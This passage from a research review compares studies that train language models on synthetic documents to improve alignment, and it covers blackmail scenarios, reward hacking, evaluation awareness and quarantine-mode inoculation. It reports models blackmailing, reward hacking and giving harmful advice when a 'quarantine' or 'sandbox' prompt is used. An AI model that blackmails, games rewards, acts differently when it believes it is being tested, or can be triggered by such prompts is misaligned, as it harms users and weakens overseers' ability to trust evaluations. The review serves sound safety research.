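The researchers list several changes that might have produced a different result, including a larger dose than 340 million tokens. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens in their main models, but 500 million late in training also had large effects, so the dose alone is unlikely to explain the result. It might still matter in combination with model size or the amount of later reinforcement learning.

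They also suggest adding the documents earlier. Tice and colleagues found that adding them at the very end worked nearly as well in finished assistants as including them throughout, but those assistants had no reinforcement learning afterwards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested different starting points for another set of interventions, which targeted refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the interventions began partway through pretraining, but a second generation method worked better when they began at the start. The best time may therefore depend on the property a developer wants.

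Other kinds of document might carry over better than stories about fictional AIs. OpenAI's researchers propose demonstrations of good behaviour, documents about the model's own spec, and examples of reasoning about whether an action complies with it.

Finally, the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. According to another post on OpenAI's alignment blog, awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. This could explain why both kinds of document helped, because a model that has read thousands of accounts of AIs facing a moral choice may recognise such a choice in a test. The two largest gains over the copy without documents came on the blackmail scenario and the benchmark of trade-offs. Both are constructed tests, which fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The researchers could partly check the explanation by counting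 how often each copy's written reasoning mentions being tested.

### Positive results at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reported much more encouraging results two months later. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These documents were not about blackmail or similar temptations, so the scenario tested the models on something far from their training material. The rate kept falling as they increased the documents to about 350 million tokens, almost as much as OpenAI used.

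Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvement would last. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They report that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout. This shows that the effect can survive reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, but not that it would survive training that rewards only correct programs or accidentally rewards cheating. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

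Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, but it is unclear what the documents contributed, because Anthropic also changed its example conversations and reinforcement learning tasks. Haiku 4.5 had also been trained on scenarios like those in the test.

Outsiders can read the constitution, many of the prompts that generated the documents, and a general description of the procedure, but they cannot inspect the full corpus or retrain the base models. Another laboratory could follow the description and still fail to reproduce the result, because small changes in the procedure had large effects. In the experiment where the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out this step raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%.

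In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported a similar project on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short description of desirable traits, then generated blog posts, emails, research papers and forum threads about a world in which Gemini has these traits. They trained the model on these documents, then on conversations in which an assistant showed the same traits. These single-turn conversations mostly involved giving difficult advice.

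All four safety tests differed from that material in at least one way. In the first, one model played a therapist and another played a client who tried to get the therapist to confirm delusions. In the second, an agent faced pressure to break constraints to meet a performance target, and in the third, an agent faced a threat to its autonomy or goals. In the fourth, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait. The example conversations improved results on all four tests. Adding the documents improved results on most of them, often on top of the gain from the conversations.

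For many weeks, training on documents gave the team no benefit and often severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some had lost the ability to use software tools, which could look like a principled refusal to carry out a harmful task. The team improved its method partly by using results from the auditing test, so that test was no longer fully independent of the training. A new test, written after the team had settled on its method, would give a fairer estimate.

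Google DeepMind does not report any reinforcement learning after these stages, so its study cannot show whether the traits would last through it. Other teams could apply the recipe to an open model, but they cannot repeat the experiment on Gemini 3 Flash because Google keeps the model's weights private. Google DeepMind also did not systematically test which of its many changes made the documents effective.

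*Constitutional Midtraining*, by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), falls between these results and OpenAI's. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, documents about a constitution helped in several settings after supervised fine-tuning, but helped less when models had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict. A study that tested only cooperative conversations could easily miss this pattern.

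### How much a result depends on its settings

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents for a narrower purpose, to let a model train on partly harmful data without becoming harmful in general. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary as the name of a quarantine mode, and wrote documents in which AIs misbehave in this mode but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, with a prompt stating that the model was in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

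The method worked fairly well on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. The model trained on the documents gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control with the same prompts but no documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still picked up harmless features of the training conversations, such as answering in German. A simpler method, in which the training prompt openly asked for harmful advice, worked better on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests.

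The result varied considerably with the model and the quantity of documents. The same recipe was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but made little difference to harmful advice. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the settings using the 120-billion-parameter model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of tuning. Of the quantities tested, 300 million tokens worked best, with a harmful advice rate of 26% in a repeated run, compared with 38% for 1.8 billion tokens.

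The wording of the prompt could also bring the behaviour back. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model in ordinary words, without the new token, that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%. Even "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. A developer who tested only the standard prompt would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Results from documents on harmless subjects give reason to doubt the intended mechanism. In one set, the AI related every question to baking while in quarantine mode. Harmless documents like these lowered broader misalignment by about 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the broader benefit may therefore come from the model learning that quarantine mode is special, whatever the AI does in it.

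O'Brien and colleagues have released their models and other materials, so outsiders can check far more of their work than of Anthropic's or Google's. But their general fine-tuning used 200,000 conversations, while Nemotron's own post-training used 7 million reasoning examples. All their tests were also single-turn.

Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking had a similar aim but increased misalignment. After their 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for versions without the documents. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because each condition had four or five runs and the two ranges of scores don't overlap.

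Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. The model had probably learned in pretraining that reward hacking goes with bad behaviour. In a further experiment, they wrote documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, which the model did not already associate with it. After learning to reward hack, that model gave more consequentialist answers. The explanation would also fit the quarantine token, which had no meaning before training. But the token appeared in the prompt throughout the harmful training, whereas Jose and Stastny's models had no such cue. Repeating their reinforcement learning with a quarantine token in the prompt would help show which difference mattered.

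### Comparing the studies

| Study | Model | Documents | Later training | Furthest tests | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Stories of AIs choosing well, up to 5.5 billion tokens | Fine-tuning and preference training | Textbook questions with two options | Large |
| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini | Stories from the same collection, 340 million tokens | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, no safety training | Agentic tasks | Clear only on near tests |
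| Kutasov and colleagues | Small and medium Claude models | Constitution and stories, about 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agentic blackmail and sabotage | Large and lasting |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Descriptions of Gemini's traits | Example conversations showing the traits | Agentic tasks and long conversations | Positive on most tests |
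| O'Brien and colleagues | 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters | Bad behaviour confined to a mode, 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on harmful advice | Varied single-turn tests | Good at 120 billion, mixed elsewhere |
| Jose and Stastny | 70 billion parameters | Reward hacking as acceptable, 200 million tokens | Reinforcement learning that taught reward hacking | Agentic tasks and long conversations | Harmful |

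Four of the six studies used between 200 and 350 million tokens, so the amount of data doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. How far the tests were from the training data doesn't distinguish them either, because Anthropic and Google both found improvements in agents.

The kind of document probably matters more. Both companies wrote about the model they were training and explained why it behaves as it does, while OpenAI's documents were about other AIs. But documents about other AIs can help in at least one setting. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misaligned behaviour with just 14 million tokens of stories that were not specifically about such temptations and were meant to change what the model expected of AIs in general.

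Later training differed even more, and this difference is the most plausible explanation for much of the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour that the documents described, and Google's example conversations demonstrated it. OpenAI's training was mostly about mathematics and code, but it still improved the scores of all three copies on every chat test except blackmail. That improvement could have hidden differences caused by the documents.

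Blackmail is also the test on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's results agree. Both companies adapted the same published scenario, and in both cases the model trained on aligned documents did better than the model trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. If so, the documents would matter most where later training gives little guidance, which fits OpenAI's result. But that result comes from one test with one run per condition, so a developer should treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

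Training that opposes the desired behaviour is a harder case. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) started with models trained to have a particular character, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful compliance or reward hacking. Afterwards, it made little difference whether the original training had explained the reasons for its rules. If that also holds for documents, the explanations that helped in Li and colleagues' experiments may not protect a model from badly designed rewards.

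### Tests that could connect small experiments to frontier models

Repeating an experiment at several model sizes shows whether the effect grows, shrinks or changes direction. Two sizes are not enough. The Nemotron models responded better as size increased to 120 billion parameters and worse above that, so comparing only two of them would have hidden the reversal. Results from the smallest model can also mislead. Baines and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters did not respond to the dispatch documents at any quantity they tried, although larger Gemma models did.

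The experimenter should tune the number of documents and the learning rate separately at each model size on one set of tests, then report results on another. Otherwise an apparent effect of size may only reflect settings that suited one model. Testing three sizes with three seeds each, plus a matched control for each seed, would require 18 training runs. That is expensive for pretraining but feasible for SDF on small and medium models.

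The next step is to add realistic reinforcement learning and measure the gap between the treated model and its control as training proceeds. For example, if the gap falls from 40 points to 30 and then stays at 29, it has probably levelled off. If it falls from 40 to 20 to 10, it may disappear in a longer run, even though the treated model is still ahead when the experiment stops. The experimenter should therefore publish the gap throughout training, not only at the end.

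The kind of reinforcement learning should also vary. Starting from the same pair of models, one branch could train on ordinary mathematics and code, a second on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, and a third on tasks with flaws that a model can exploit. Comparing the first two would show whether the different rewards can explain the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the dispatch experiments, reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents, which suggests that fine-tuning alone is a poor substitute for it. OLMo 3's published prompts and rewards are a starting point, though frontier companies use far more reinforcement learning.

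Only developers can run the closest test, a matched control inside their own pipeline. A company could take a checkpoint from before alignment midtraining, train one copy on the alignment documents and another on unrelated text, and then put both through its normal post-training. Using a small production model would save money. OpenAI's experiment came close to this, but the control copy got no text in place of the documents, and the post-training left out safety.

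The company could report the number of runs, the quantity and general type of the documents, what the later training rewarded, and how the two copies differed on each test, all without publishing its corpus. An outside group could write the far tests and withhold them until training had finished, so the company could not tune its method to them. Running the same two copies on a sample of real conversations would also give some evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in practice, which tempting scenarios cannot provide.

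### How far undisclosed recipes limit the conclusions

Baines and colleagues argue that there is not enough public evidence to conclude that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They also expect frontier companies to have more effective methods than theirs. Both points are reasonable, but if the companies' methods are better, failures in public experiments, including their own, do not show that those methods fail, and outsiders cannot assume that they succeed either.

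Developers already use controlled results to decide what to try. Google DeepMind adapted its procedure from published work by Li and colleagues and by Anthropic, and the documents that Tice and colleagues released made OpenAI's experiment possible. A result can guide developers even if it does not carry over unchanged. OpenAI's researchers learned that stories which worked on a small model were not enough for their own model, and they could list specific alternatives to test next.

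The secrecy is therefore most damaging to claims about frequency and about which part of a company's training works. It matters much less for a finding such as harmful advice reappearing under a "sandbox" prompt, because a developer can add that prompt to its own tests whether or not its recipe resembles the one O'Brien and colleagues used.
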